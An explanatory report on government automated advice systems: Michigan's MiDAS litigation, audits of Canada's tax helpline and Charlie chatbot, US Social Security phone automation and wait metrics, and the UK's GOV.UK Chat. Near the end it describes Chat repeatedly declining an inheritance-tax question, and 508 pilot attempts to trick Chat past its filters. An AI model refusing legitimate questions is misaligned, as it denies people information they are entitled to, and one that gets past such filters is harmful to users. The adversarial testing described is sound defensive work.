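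Bauserman sued for damages in state court in September 2015. The agency argued that he had filed too late, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit started on the day the state took a person's property. The ruling kept Bauserman and Broe in the case but excluded a third plaintiff, Karl Williams.

The agency next argued that claimants already had a remedy under unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument 4–3 in July 2022. It held that people can sue the state for damages over violations of their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The court found that appealing a benefits decision was not an adequate remedy because these plaintiffs sought compensation for losing property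 without a fair chance to be heard. Dissenting justices argued that only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The majority assumed for its ruling that the plaintiffs' account was true, and the case settled without a trial.

A judge approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than nine years after the agency billed Bauserman and more than ten after MiDAS began issuing findings. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Because the findings were formal decisions followed by seizures, the plaintiffs could point to a specific loss of property, which is harder for someone who acted on a chatbot's wrong advice.

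The vendors and officials faced a separate federal suit, *Cahoo*. FAST Enterprises and CSG argued that the agency had set the rules and was solely responsible. The judge disagreed and let the claims against both companies go forward, because FAST had built the system and CSG had monitored its performance.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court gave the officials Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. By then the lower court had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and only four individual claims remained. The state had sent these four people notices and offered them appeals before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The claims against the two vendors were still pending.

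Moffett-Massey lost the director's job in January 2017 but stayed on the leadership team of the agency's parent body, according to the agency's *Michigan UIA to improve customer service* (2017). The state gave claimants little explanation. When the Free Press repeatedly asked whether the data transfer had gone wrong, a spokesman promised an answer but never gave one.

### The replacement system

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. Bridge Michigan reported that the state chose Deloitte to build a new system for $78 million over 10 years, due to launch by 2025. The project ran late, and the agency scheduled the employers' side of the system, called MiUI, for February 2026 (*UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade*, 2026). It moved claimants over later. In July 2026, new state rules revised the appeal process and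 gave people more chances to apply for hardship waivers, according to FOX 2's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect*.

The agency shut down online claims for a week during the move to MiUI. Its director, Jason Palmer, told people to file afterwards without penalty but warned that they might still get a notice calling their claim late (CBS News, *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*). He said staff would deal with these notices.

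## Canada's tax helpline and its chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) answers the public's questions by phone and through a chatbot called Charlie. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested both and found that the accuracy of tax advice from staff was low. This provides a human baseline that Michigan lacks, because Michigan never measured how often its staff would have made wrong fraud findings without the computer.

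### The test calls

Between February and May 2025, the auditors called the agency's contact centres 167 times with general questions, which staff can answer without opening a taxpayer's file. Staff gave accurate answers 17% of the time on individual tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. Only about a third of the answers on benefits and business tax were complete. The auditors waited 33 minutes on average to reach someone, then spent more than a quarter of the conversation on hold while staff looked something up or transferred them.

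About 50 of the calls concerned individual tax. For a sample of that size, a score of 17% gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%, so a true accuracy rate outside that range would be hard to reconcile with the result. The interval doesn't account for how the auditors chose their questions. They did not publish the questions, so outsiders can't judge whether these were typical of what callers ask.

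### Six questions for the chatbots

Charlie was a scripted chatbot at the time. The auditors asked it six questions, two on each subject, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five correctly.

Six questions give only a very rough estimate of a chatbot's accuracy. For two correct answers out of six, the exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 78%. A chatbot with an accuracy above 78% would have less than a 2.5% chance of getting two or fewer right, and one with an accuracy below 4% would have less than a 2.5% chance of getting two or more right. For five correct answers out of six, the interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

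If the questions were typical, the test shows that the scripted Charlie was not highly accurate. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would score two or less about once in 800 tries. But one that is right 70% of the time would do so about 7% of the time, so the test can't rule out 70% accuracy, the threshold the agency once used for Charlie. The test also doesn't establish that the public tools were better. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a 24% chance of a gap at least this wide between two equally accurate systems. With only two questions per subject, the test provides almost no information about accuracy on any one subject.

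Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs that Charlie was "a little more accurate" than staff on personal tax, according to Castanet's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff*. She was comparing Charlie's score on all three subjects with the staff score on their worst one. The three staff scores average 42%, compared with Charlie's 33%. Hogan also said, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, that the agency had given Charlie information only on personal income tax, so it did poorly on business questions.

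### Why the agency had not noticed

The agency had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% every year since 2019, based on evaluators' reviews of recorded calls. An earlier audit, in 2017, had found that the agency's reviews did not check whether callers received accurate information, and its phone system at the time could not record calls. The agency replaced the system and later expanded its reviews, from almost 20,000 calls in 2023–24 to more than 132,000 in 2024–25. Evaluators follow a standard checklist, and team leaders do not assess their own teams, according to the agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026).

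The auditors rechecked 51 of these evaluations. For business tax, the agency's evaluators had rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and 50% complete. For individual tax, the evaluators had passed 87% of calls, while the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. For benefits, both groups rated 80% of calls accurate, but the auditors rated 60% complete.

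The evaluators overlooked some wrong answers and many more incomplete ones. For example, a clerk might tell a mother which benefit she qualifies for but not that she must file a tax return every year to keep receiving it. Everything the clerk says is true, so neither the mother nor an evaluator is likely to object, but the mother may lose the benefit. Some evaluators also assessed only part of a call. One marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the clerk's other answers were wrong.

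Staff had little incentive to be accurate. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of a clerk's performance score, so a clerk who never gave a correct answer could in principle still score 91%. Productivity made up 45%, split equally between call length and keeping to the schedule, which included taking calls until one minute before a break. Checking an unfamiliar rule makes a call longer, and call length counted two and a half times as much as accuracy and completeness. The agency's managers told MPs that quality also counted for 45%, but most of that was for things like verifying the caller's identity, following procedure and communicating well.

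The agency spent about 130,000 hours on evaluations in 2024–25 but only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback and training, or less than half an hour per clerk. The notes clerks received were often just web links or a brief comment.

The auditors found that when an evaluator caught an error, nobody gave the caller the correct information. This was a failure of escalation, since the agency had detected the error and could have fixed it. Phoning back would often have been easy, because staff confirm a caller's identity before discussing her account. The agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* lists 164,616 evaluations with 92% accuracy, which implies that evaluators found wrong information in about 13,000 of them.

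The agency also took reassurance from a survey in which 77% of callers said they were satisfied. The survey covered fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to get through. Yearly complaints about the contact centres rose from 1,673 to 4,104 over three years.

### Test calls and recorded calls

The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each subject. Staff did much better on these than on the test calls.

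| Accuracy of staff answers | Test calls (general questions) | Recorded calls (general questions) | Recorded calls (account-specific questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Many account-specific questions are easier to answer than general ones. A clerk can read the status of a benefit application off the screen or send a copy of a document. About 45% of account-specific questions concerned problems with the agency's online portal. For a general question, such as whether someone is eligible for a credit, the clerk has to find the right rule and apply it to the caller's circumstances. On business tax, however, staff did worse on account-specific questions than on general ones.

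This does not explain why staff also did better on general questions in the recordings than in the test calls. Part of the reason may be that real callers ask some easy questions, such as how to contact another part of the agency, while every test question was about tax or benefits. Chance may also contribute. About a fifth of the calls that staff answer are general, so each percentage in the middle column probably comes from only about ten calls.

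The agency accepted the audit's findings but disputed how others used them. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), it fairly objected that the 17% applied only to general questions on individual tax. Gérard Deltell, a Conservative MP, had told a parliamentary committee that callers received wrong information "four times out of five". But if a fifth of individual tax calls are general and the rest are account-specific, the auditors' figures imply an overall accuracy on individual tax of between 78% and 84%, depending on whether the test calls or the recordings are used for the general questions.

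Ministers made a weaker argument about sample size. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, stressed that the auditors had looked at "50 calls out of 32 million", as recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). But the precision of a random sample depends on how many calls it contains and hardly on how many the agency receives. Wayne Long, the junior minister for the agency, said in the committee's *Evidence* (2025) that he would take the agency's sample of 100,000 over the auditors' 167 "any day". A large sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for evaluators who pass incomplete answers.

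The agency's own accuracy figures also conflict with the audit, which is another reason to doubt them. Its evaluators rate staff as 94% accurate on general questions and 91% on account-specific ones. On individual tax and benefits, the auditors found staff less accurate on general questions than on account-specific ones, and the general score in the test calls was far below the agency's. The evaluators missed too few errors in the 51 rechecked evaluations to explain a gap this large. The auditors may have asked unusually hard questions, or the evaluators may apply a looser standard to general advice, where they have no account record to compare it with.

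### Calls with no option of an agent

In autumn 2024 the agency resumed deflecting calls to its phone menu, with no option to speak to an agent. The audit report shows that deflected calls rose from about 1.4 million in 2023–24 to about 8.6 million in 2024–25, or from 6% to 27% of all calls received. About 85% of the deflected calls in 2024–25 were about individual tax. In April 2025 alone, as the filing deadline approached, the agency deflected more than 4 million calls. These figures count calls, so someone who called three times may be counted three times.

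Calls rose by 30% between the two years, while the number of clerks fell by 22%, from 5,837 to 4,547. By the end of May 2025 there were 3,530 clerks. A caller who doubted an earlier answer and rang back could reach a menu that offered no way to check it.

Access has since improved. The agency rehired staff in autumn 2025, and in the 2026 tax season it answered over 75% of unique callers, up from about 35% the previous July. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers callers received. François Boileau, the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, received 3,558 complaints in 2025–26, up 27%, and contact centres were the top concern, according to AM800 CKLW's *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report* (2026). CJWW reported that incomplete or unclear information from staff was among the most common complaints.

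### The generative version of Charlie

Charlie had cost more than C$18 million by late 2025, mostly in salaries, and people had asked it over 18 million questions since its launch in 2020. These figures come from documents tabled in Parliament and reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). The article's headline calls the new chatbot "wrong most of the time", but that claim is based on the six questions the auditors asked the scripted version.

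The agency had already been testing a version of Charlie that uses generative AI. Its briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), report that this trial version answered 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. In November 2025 the agency upgraded Charlie to generative AI and expanded its source material from 6,000 of the agency's web pages to over 18,000. The new Charlie also takes more complex questions from businesses, such as those about tax credits, according to *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025).

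The agency told Parliament that Charlie was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before the release. It said it could not determine exactly how many questions Charlie had answered correctly in use without reviewing every transcript. The agency could still estimate the figure from a random sample, as it does for its staff, though it may have less to sample from for Charlie. *CRA's online chat services*, the agency's guide for users, says the agency stores transcripts of chats with staff for quality assurance but keeps questions to the chatbot only temporarily.

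Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time*, published in June 2026, reported a target as a result. It was based on internal records obtained by Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa news service, in which 90% was a benchmark that managers had set for the chatbot, so it doesn't supply the missing error rate. A report in the records, dated 29 October, just before the November upgrade, shows that only 36.4% of users who left feedback were satisfied, and many asked for a live agent. These users may have been unusually annoyed, and some wanted the chatbot to fix a problem when it could only give information.

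The records also contain plausible errors. The chatbot directed users to obsolete tax forms and wrongly told someone that they could still change their direct deposit details by phone. A taxpayer who believed this might discover the mistake only after waiting on hold. When another user asked what an "OCCR underpayment" was, the chatbot replied that the question might be outside its expertise, which was unhelpful but at least let the user know to ask elsewhere.

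In the 2026 tax season the chatbot handled more than 657,000 questions in about 445,000 sessions, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). The agency gave no accuracy figure. If the chatbot was right 90% of the time, it would have given about 66,000 wrong answers in just under ten weeks.

### Getting from the chatbot to a person

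Whether a user can get a wrong answer corrected depends partly on the handover from the chatbot to staff. The agency offers this only to people who have signed in to their online account, on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time. The chatbot picks an agent and passes on a summary of the conversation so that the user doesn't have to start again. If the chatbot misread the question, the summary may repeat the error.

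On the agency's public web pages, the same chatbot can't transfer users to staff, so people locked out of their accounts can't reach staff by chat, although the agency estimates that lockouts generate about 300,000 calls a year. Chat staff also send questions about business income, rental income and capital gains to the phone lines. When the agency expanded the chatbot to complex business questions, it therefore added a subject on which chat staff often can't correct the chatbot's errors.

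The agency advises users to check the chatbot's answers with a professional and to use them at their own risk. Taxpayers who act on wrong advice from the agency still owe the tax, though it can waive penalties and interest.

### Whether the chatbot is better than the staff

The case for AI starts with the poor performance of staff. Auditors found that staff answered general questions, the kind the chatbot handles, correctly between 17% and 56% of the time. The chatbot could be an improvement even if its true accuracy were well below 90%, and it is available at night and has no queue. The agency also graded clerks on the length of their calls, which gave them a reason to hurry that doesn't apply to the chatbot. Clerks start with as little as two weeks of classroom training, and many work on temporary contracts. According to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and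 calls for simplification, automation* (2026), Boileau, whose office hears the complaints, thinks the agency could make better use of chatbots, as long as people still make the decisions on taxpayers' accounts.

But this compares the agency's test of its chatbot with the auditors' test of its staff. By the agency's own measures, staff are 94% accurate on general questions and the chatbot about 90%. If the auditors are right that the agency's evaluations overstate staff accuracy, its test of the chatbot may overstate accuracy too. The auditors' own comparison avoids this problem, but it used six questions and an older version of Charlie. Nobody has published a test that puts the same questions to the staff and the current chatbot.

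The case against relying on AI is that the agency would oversee it with the same weak quality control that let staff give poor general advice for years while the agency reported high accuracy. The agency doesn't publish an accuracy figure for the chatbot. In Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy and digital technology, argued that the agency should first work out why its staff get answers wrong. A chatbot that draws on the agency's web pages may repeat mistakes caused by unclear or outdated official guidance, but it may avoid those caused by pressure to finish calls quickly.

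The agency has been slow to fix its quality control. In July 2025, to save money, it cut its monthly reviews from eight calls per clerk to five. It planned to automate part of the review process that autumn and to finish redesigning its evaluations by September 2026. In February 2026, Melanie Serjak, an assistant commissioner, told MPs that the 9% weight for accuracy and completeness had not yet changed because the agency still had to plan the change and consult the union.

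Anyone with a list of tax questions and verified answers could test the chatbot, Charlie, on the whole list in an afternoon, without waiting for any of this. The auditors spent an average of 50 minutes on each test call to the helpline, most of it in the queue.

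## The US Social Security phone line

Canada's auditors judged the tax helpline by calling it and checking the answers. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has published no such test of the automated answers on its own, much busier line. SSA pays benefits to about 74 million people, many of them elderly or disabled. Its national 800 number received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. Automation handled 35 million of them and staff handled 33 million, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit because she doubted SSA's published waiting times.

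### What a caller meets

A caller first reaches an automated system, which works day and night. It can confirm what benefits she receives, look up the status of a claim, order a replacement Medicare card or send her a form. Its chatbot answers 74 frequently asked questions. On weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. she can ask for a member of staff instead. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call her back and keeps her place in the queue.

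By callers' accounts, the chatbot picks from prepared answers, so it is unlikely to invent a rule. But it can pick an answer to a different question. Suppose a woman asks how much of her monthly payment SSA will withhold to recover an earlier overpayment. From late April 2025 the standard rate was 50% for Social Security benefits but 10% for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a separate benefit for disabled and elderly people with little money. If she receives SSI and the chatbot gives her the Social Security rate, she hears an official rule that doesn't apply to her. A prepared answer can also go out of date. SSA raised the Social Security rate from 10% to 100% in March 2025 and cut it to 50% weeks later.

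### A chatbot that earlier officials had held back

SSA moved the 800 number to a new phone platform in August 2024, under President Biden, and former officials say they had already worked on a chatbot for it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer at the time, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that her team wanted to clean up the chatbot's policy data before release so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. In her view, the Trump administration released it first and planned to fix it later. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, had heard from a former executive that the agency was using stock answers, not adjusted for individual circumstances, and watching how well they worked. SSA did not reply to KFF Health News. These accounts come from former staff, some of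 them critics of the agency's new leaders, and include no error rate.

John McGing, a retired SSA employee in Maryland, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. Whatever he said, the chatbot gave stock answers to more general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an agent only after the chatbot seemed to malfunction. McGing could easily detect the failure because he knew he hadn't received an answer, but he had no reliable way to escalate it.

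Some frequent callers learned how to get past the automated system. Savin, Freitag and Borus, in *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists between July and September 2025. Several said it was very hard to reach an agent in the first weeks, until they worked out which keyword to repeat to get connected. People who call only once every few years are unlikely to know the keyword.

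### Ten times as many automated calls

SSA said it served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before. The audit figures imply that automation produced all of this growth. The calls it handled rose from about 3.6 million to 34.7 million, while the calls that staff handled fell from roughly 37.5 million to 33.1 million.

The true growth may be somewhat smaller. Until April 2025, SSA counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a lost card and then about office locations was counted twice. The auditors also did not check the 2024 figures, which came from an older phone system. But after correcting the count, SSA served about 5.1 million callers a month from May to September 2025, still about 50% above the 2024 average.

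SSA was losing staff over the same period. It had about 7,500 (13%) fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Staff available for the 800 number fell from 4,672 in October 2024 to 4,052 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer, SSA's main measure of waiting, fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Automation had been handling millions of calls a month well before then, so the July improvement probably came more from the extra staff than from automation.

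Field office staff do none of their usual duties on the days they answer the 800 number. By early 2026 SSA was also sending employees who normally process benefits to the phones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). One field office employee said that most callers wanted to know why SSA hadn't processed their claim or paperwork, and that it hadn't because the people who would have done it were answering phones. If that is typical, the reassignments are causing some of the calls by delaying claims and paperwork.

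SSA disputes that the reassignments do harm. After Democratic senators complained about them, a spokesperson said that technology and better processes had made the agency efficient enough to spare the staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line* (2026). Managers told the auditors that they were monitoring field office wait times and had found no major problems, but the auditors did not examine the field offices.

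### How callbacks lower the average wait

Average speed of answer covers only the time callers spend on hold. If a caller accepts a callback when the system first offers it, SSA counts the wait as zero, however long the callback takes to arrive. The invented figures below show the effect for ten people who all reach staff.

| | Hold for 50 minutes | Get a callback after 100 minutes | Average speed of answer | Average time until they speak to staff |
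|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 people | 7 people | 15 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Tuesday | 1 person | 9 people | 5 minutes | 95 minutes |

On Monday, the three people on hold wait 50 minutes each. The reported average is 15 minutes because it is taken over all ten callers, although nobody reaches staff in under 50. On Tuesday, two more people choose a callback instead of holding. The reported average falls to 5 minutes, while the average time to reach staff rises by ten minutes.

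SSA's real figures for fiscal 2025 were similar to Monday's. Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million people. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), those on hold waited 59 minutes on average and those called back waited 109 minutes. The average speed of answer was 15.9 minutes, but weighting the two waits by the number of callers gives an average of roughly 95 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than holding because callers can do other things, but they are still waiting for an answer.

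The Inspector General had apparently planned to publish a combined figure of this kind. The Washington Post obtained a draft of the audit that included a "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The measure disappeared after SSA reviewed the draft, according to the Post's account as quoted in Common Dreams' *Now We Know Why Trump Fired the Inspector General at Social Security*. The published audit does give the holding and callback times separately, and it states that counting callbacks as zero lowers the average.

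SSA's public statements were less careful. In a November 2025 letter to Congress (Social Security Administration, *Commissioner Bisignano Sends End of Year Letter to Congress*, 2025), Commissioner Frank Bisignano wrote that the agency had cut "wait times" from 28 minutes to 15. Both figures were average speeds of answer. By then the public could no longer easily check the waits. In spring 2025 SSA's website had shown the current waits on hold and for a callback, updated every two minutes. In July the agency removed them and kept four measures, including the average speed of answer and the number of automated calls. Bisignano told lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

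Waits got shorter by every measure in the audit. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 1 hour 49 minutes to 1 hour 2 minutes.

### Calls that ended without service

About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without the caller getting any service, and none of the waiting-time averages include them. About 3 million of these calls came when the lines were full, and the caller heard a message to try later. SSA classed most of the rest, 21.3 million calls, as "abandoned in queue".

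SSA counts a call as abandoned if the caller hung up while on hold, missed three callback attempts, or was never called back. The agency cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day. Someone who asks for a callback in the afternoon may therefore wait until evening, hear nothing, and be recorded as having abandoned the call. The auditors gave only a total for the three groups, so it is unclear how often this happened. SSA also doesn't record the wait times it quotes to people who accept a callback, so it can't tell how many callbacks came on time.

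The total may include several attempts by the same person. Anyone who called to check something the chatbot had said and never got through was left with the chatbot's answer.

### No survey after an automated call

In fiscal 2025, 87% of callers who answered SSA's post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. SSA offers the survey only to people who have spoken to an employee, so it left out callers who gave up and callers served only by the automated system. The latter group made up slightly more than half of all callers served. The 87% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the chatbot performed.

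Callers who dealt only with automation can leave feedback on SSA's website, using a form that covers all the agency's services. They have to find the form themselves, and people who choose to phone are probably less inclined than most to fill in a web form.

Offering everyone the survey would help catch failures like McGing's, where the caller knows something has gone wrong, but it would rarely catch errors that sound plausible. Even callers who reached staff take the survey too soon to know whether the advice was right or whether someone will process the form they were promised.

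SSA counts a call as handled by automation if the system gave a response or completed a task and the caller didn't go on to speak to staff. This rule is better than the Postal Service's because it separates out callers who left before getting anything from the system, who numbered 3.8 million between May and September 2025. But a caller who hangs up after an irrelevant or wrong answer still appears to count as handled.

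Someone has to compare the answers with the rules to find out how often they are wrong. SSA told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls handled by staff and by automation to spot problems and improve its answers. This could be a good safeguard if reviewers read enough transcripts and know the rules well enough to notice when an answer applies to a different benefit. SSA has not published the results of these reviews. If 1% of the 34.7 million automated calls in fiscal 2025 included a wrong answer, that would be about 350,000 calls. At 5%, it would be about 1.7 million.

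Repeat calls would be another easy source of evidence. If people who ask the chatbot a particular question are unusually likely to call again within a week, its answer to that question is worth checking. This check would still miss wrong answers that callers believe.

### The agency's case

SSA's new phone system improves on the old one in some ways. The old system gave callers a busy message once about 12,000 were on the line, whereas some queues on the new one can hold 40,000. The new system had had two outages as of June 2026, compared with 13 disruptions on the old one between November 2023 and May 2024. Automation also suits simple requests such as a replacement Medicare card, and a caller who receives the card knows that the system worked.

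The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), released when the audit came out, correctly states that the audit confirmed the accuracy of the agency's figures. The auditors recalculated the monthly measures from the call data and got the same results, and they concluded that service had improved. They were checking SSA's arithmetic, so their finding that its "telephone metrics were accurate" does not show whether callers heard accurate answers. They also did not audit the new platform, and relied on SSA's own experts for what it could do.

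SSA has since reported further progress, with an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026 and 40% of calls handled by automation (Newsroom America, *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). It also reported that no callers had received a busy message in the last six months, that it had answered a larger share of calls than in any year for over a decade, and that field office waits had fallen by more than 30% since fiscal 2024. If the last figure is right, the phone reassignments did not lengthen field office waits, contrary to critics' fears, though they may still have slowed the offices' paperwork.

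The apparent size of the improvement depends on the baseline. SSA compared the 5.6 minutes with an average of 28 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 80%. Earlier in 2026 it had used a baseline of 34 minutes in one announcement and 42 in another, *A Year of Progress* (2026). The audit shows that 42 minutes was the worst monthly average, in November 2023, and that the average had already dropped to 12 minutes by September 2024, before the staff cuts and most of the growth in automation. Compared with September 2024, 5.6 minutes is a fall of about half.

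For July 2026 alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average wait of 0.6 minutes. Waits may really have become that short, in which case the system would rarely have offered callbacks, because it offers them only when the expected wait exceeds five minutes. But the average could also be that low because many callers accepted callbacks and were counted as waiting zero minutes. Data on the number of callbacks and how long people waited for them would show which explanation is correct.

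The Inspector General's latest review of the agency, issued on 6 November 2026, repeats the figure of 25 million unserved calls in fiscal 2025 but does not report how quickly calls were answered, according to Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*. The review shows that SSA still depends on reassigning staff. The agency had 48,530 permanent full-time employees at the end of September 2026, about 2,300 fewer than a year before, and had reassigned nearly 2,600 during the year to support the 800 number. The auditors again did not examine how the reassignments affected the field offices.

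### Staff who answer but cannot act

Reaching a person quickly is only useful if that person can fix the problem. Staff on the 800 number do not transfer callers to other employees, and SSA told the auditors that it has no data on transfers because they are not part of its process. When a question concerns the details of a case, staff tell the caller to ring their local field office. One lawyer told Savin and colleagues that her office went in a loop between the 800 number, the field offices and the AI system that now answers first.

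Calls to a field office may not reach that office either, because in 2025 SSA began redirecting them to less busy offices, where staff could see only part of the file. One lawyer waited up to an hour for a particular office, only to reach a different one and learn that the first was taking no more calls that day. "It's pretty easy to get a human on the line," a benefits specialist said. "They just can't help you." If an employee answers a redirected call quickly, it looks like good service in SSA's figures, even when the employee can't help.

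Savin and colleagues acknowledge limits to their interview evidence. They recruited mainly through advocates' mailing lists, and the Chicago and Philadelphia regions are over-represented. Advocates also call about cases that have gone wrong, and seldom about the simple requests that automation handles well. But the advocates know the rules and still couldn't reach the right person, and the researchers expect claimants without a representative to fare worse. Some interviewees welcomed the callbacks and wait-time estimates.

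After the interviews, SSA changed its systems so that staff in any field office should be able to see and amend any claim. This ought to have solved much of the problem, but advocates were still describing it in May 2026 in a survey by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates, *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026). An advocate in Philadelphia said that staff in other offices couldn't stop SSA from recovering an overpayment or give accurate information about a case. One in Oregon kept reaching an out-of-state office that could only send a message to the employee in charge. A respondent in Vermont thought waits might be getting shorter but callers weren't getting help once they got through.

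More than 70% of the 187 people who responded to the coalition's survey said they typically needed at least three contacts to resolve a client's issue. SSA's own survey found 87% first-contact resolution, but both figures can be right. SSA asks ordinary callers straight after the call, while the coalition asked professionals with difficult cases, who could see whether the problem was eventually solved. The most annoyed professionals may also have been the most likely to respond.

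The survey also includes errors by staff. An advocate in Michigan reported that employees gave clients the numbers of forms that don't exist, the kind of plausible error people usually associate with language models. In North Carolina, a child was waiting for benefits awarded to a parent who had died. At different times staff said that the case had never been there, that SSA had paid it, and that nobody had worked on it. After 18 months the child had received nothing. The contradictions at least made it obvious that some of the answers were wrong. A chatbot with one prepared answer per question would be more consistent, so a caller who rang twice to check could hear the same mistake both times and feel reassured.

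When ordinary calls failed, advocates used to escalate cases through SSA's regional offices or through employees they knew. In February 2025 SSA announced that it would cut its regional offices from ten to four, and advocates told Savin and colleagues that this made errors much harder to resolve. One lawyer met regularly with a field office employee to work through escalated cases, but the employee began cancelling at the last minute because SSA had assigned him to answer the phones.

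## The UK government's GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, which the UK government launched on 14 May 2026, writes a new answer to each question, whereas SSA's phone chatbot picks from prepared answers, so officials could in principle check every one before a caller hears it. GOV.UK Chat is part of the app for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and draws on about 80,000 pages of official guidance. The app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

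### From question to answer

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a Government Digital Service (GDS) paper by the team that built Chat, describes how the system works. GDS is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a more detailed record of the version tested in autumn 2025.

GOV.UK Chat rejects any question in which it detects a pattern such as an email address or a card number. A language model made by the AI company Anthropic then classifies each remaining message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and chooses a way of responding from a fixed set. A safety filter blocks inappropriate questions.

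Chat then searches the guidance. GDS has split it at its headings into roughly 700,000 passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chat converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers, so someone who asks about help with nursery fees can find a page that uses the words "tax-free childcare". The search gives extra weight to the more current and relevant types of page.

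The model is instructed to write an answer using only these passages. If GOV.UK doesn't hold a complete answer, Chat gives a partial one. A language model then checks each draft for advice, tone and quality, and withholds any that fail. The user sees the answer with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. In the pilots, the process took 10.7 seconds on average.

The filters seem good at stopping abuse. GDS counted 508 attempts in the pilots to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and none succeeded. But a missing condition is harder to catch at this stage, because a draft can match the retrieved passages and still omit an exception that appears on a page the search didn't find.

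### Declining, clarifying and handing over

In the first pilot, some users got no answer because Chat could not confidently interpret their wording. GDS then let it ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

Chat also declines requests for advice. A writer for Which?, the consumer organisation, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and Chat told her it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said its response had not met the content guidelines, which suggests the final check had stopped a draft. She rephrased the question and still got no answer.

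GOV.UK Chat declines to answer some questions, but this seems to depend more on the type of question than on the risk of error. It can answer a question that sounds like a request for facts even when the right answer depends on circumstances the user hasn't mentioned.

Chat can't transfer users to staff. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, and GDS says it is working on a handover to departments' support teams. For now, a user who needs to speak to a person has to leave the chat, contact the right department and explain the problem again.

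### How GDS measured accuracy

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes two pilots run by the Government Digital Service. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The team checked only some of the answers, scoring 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the first pilot and reviewing the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second.

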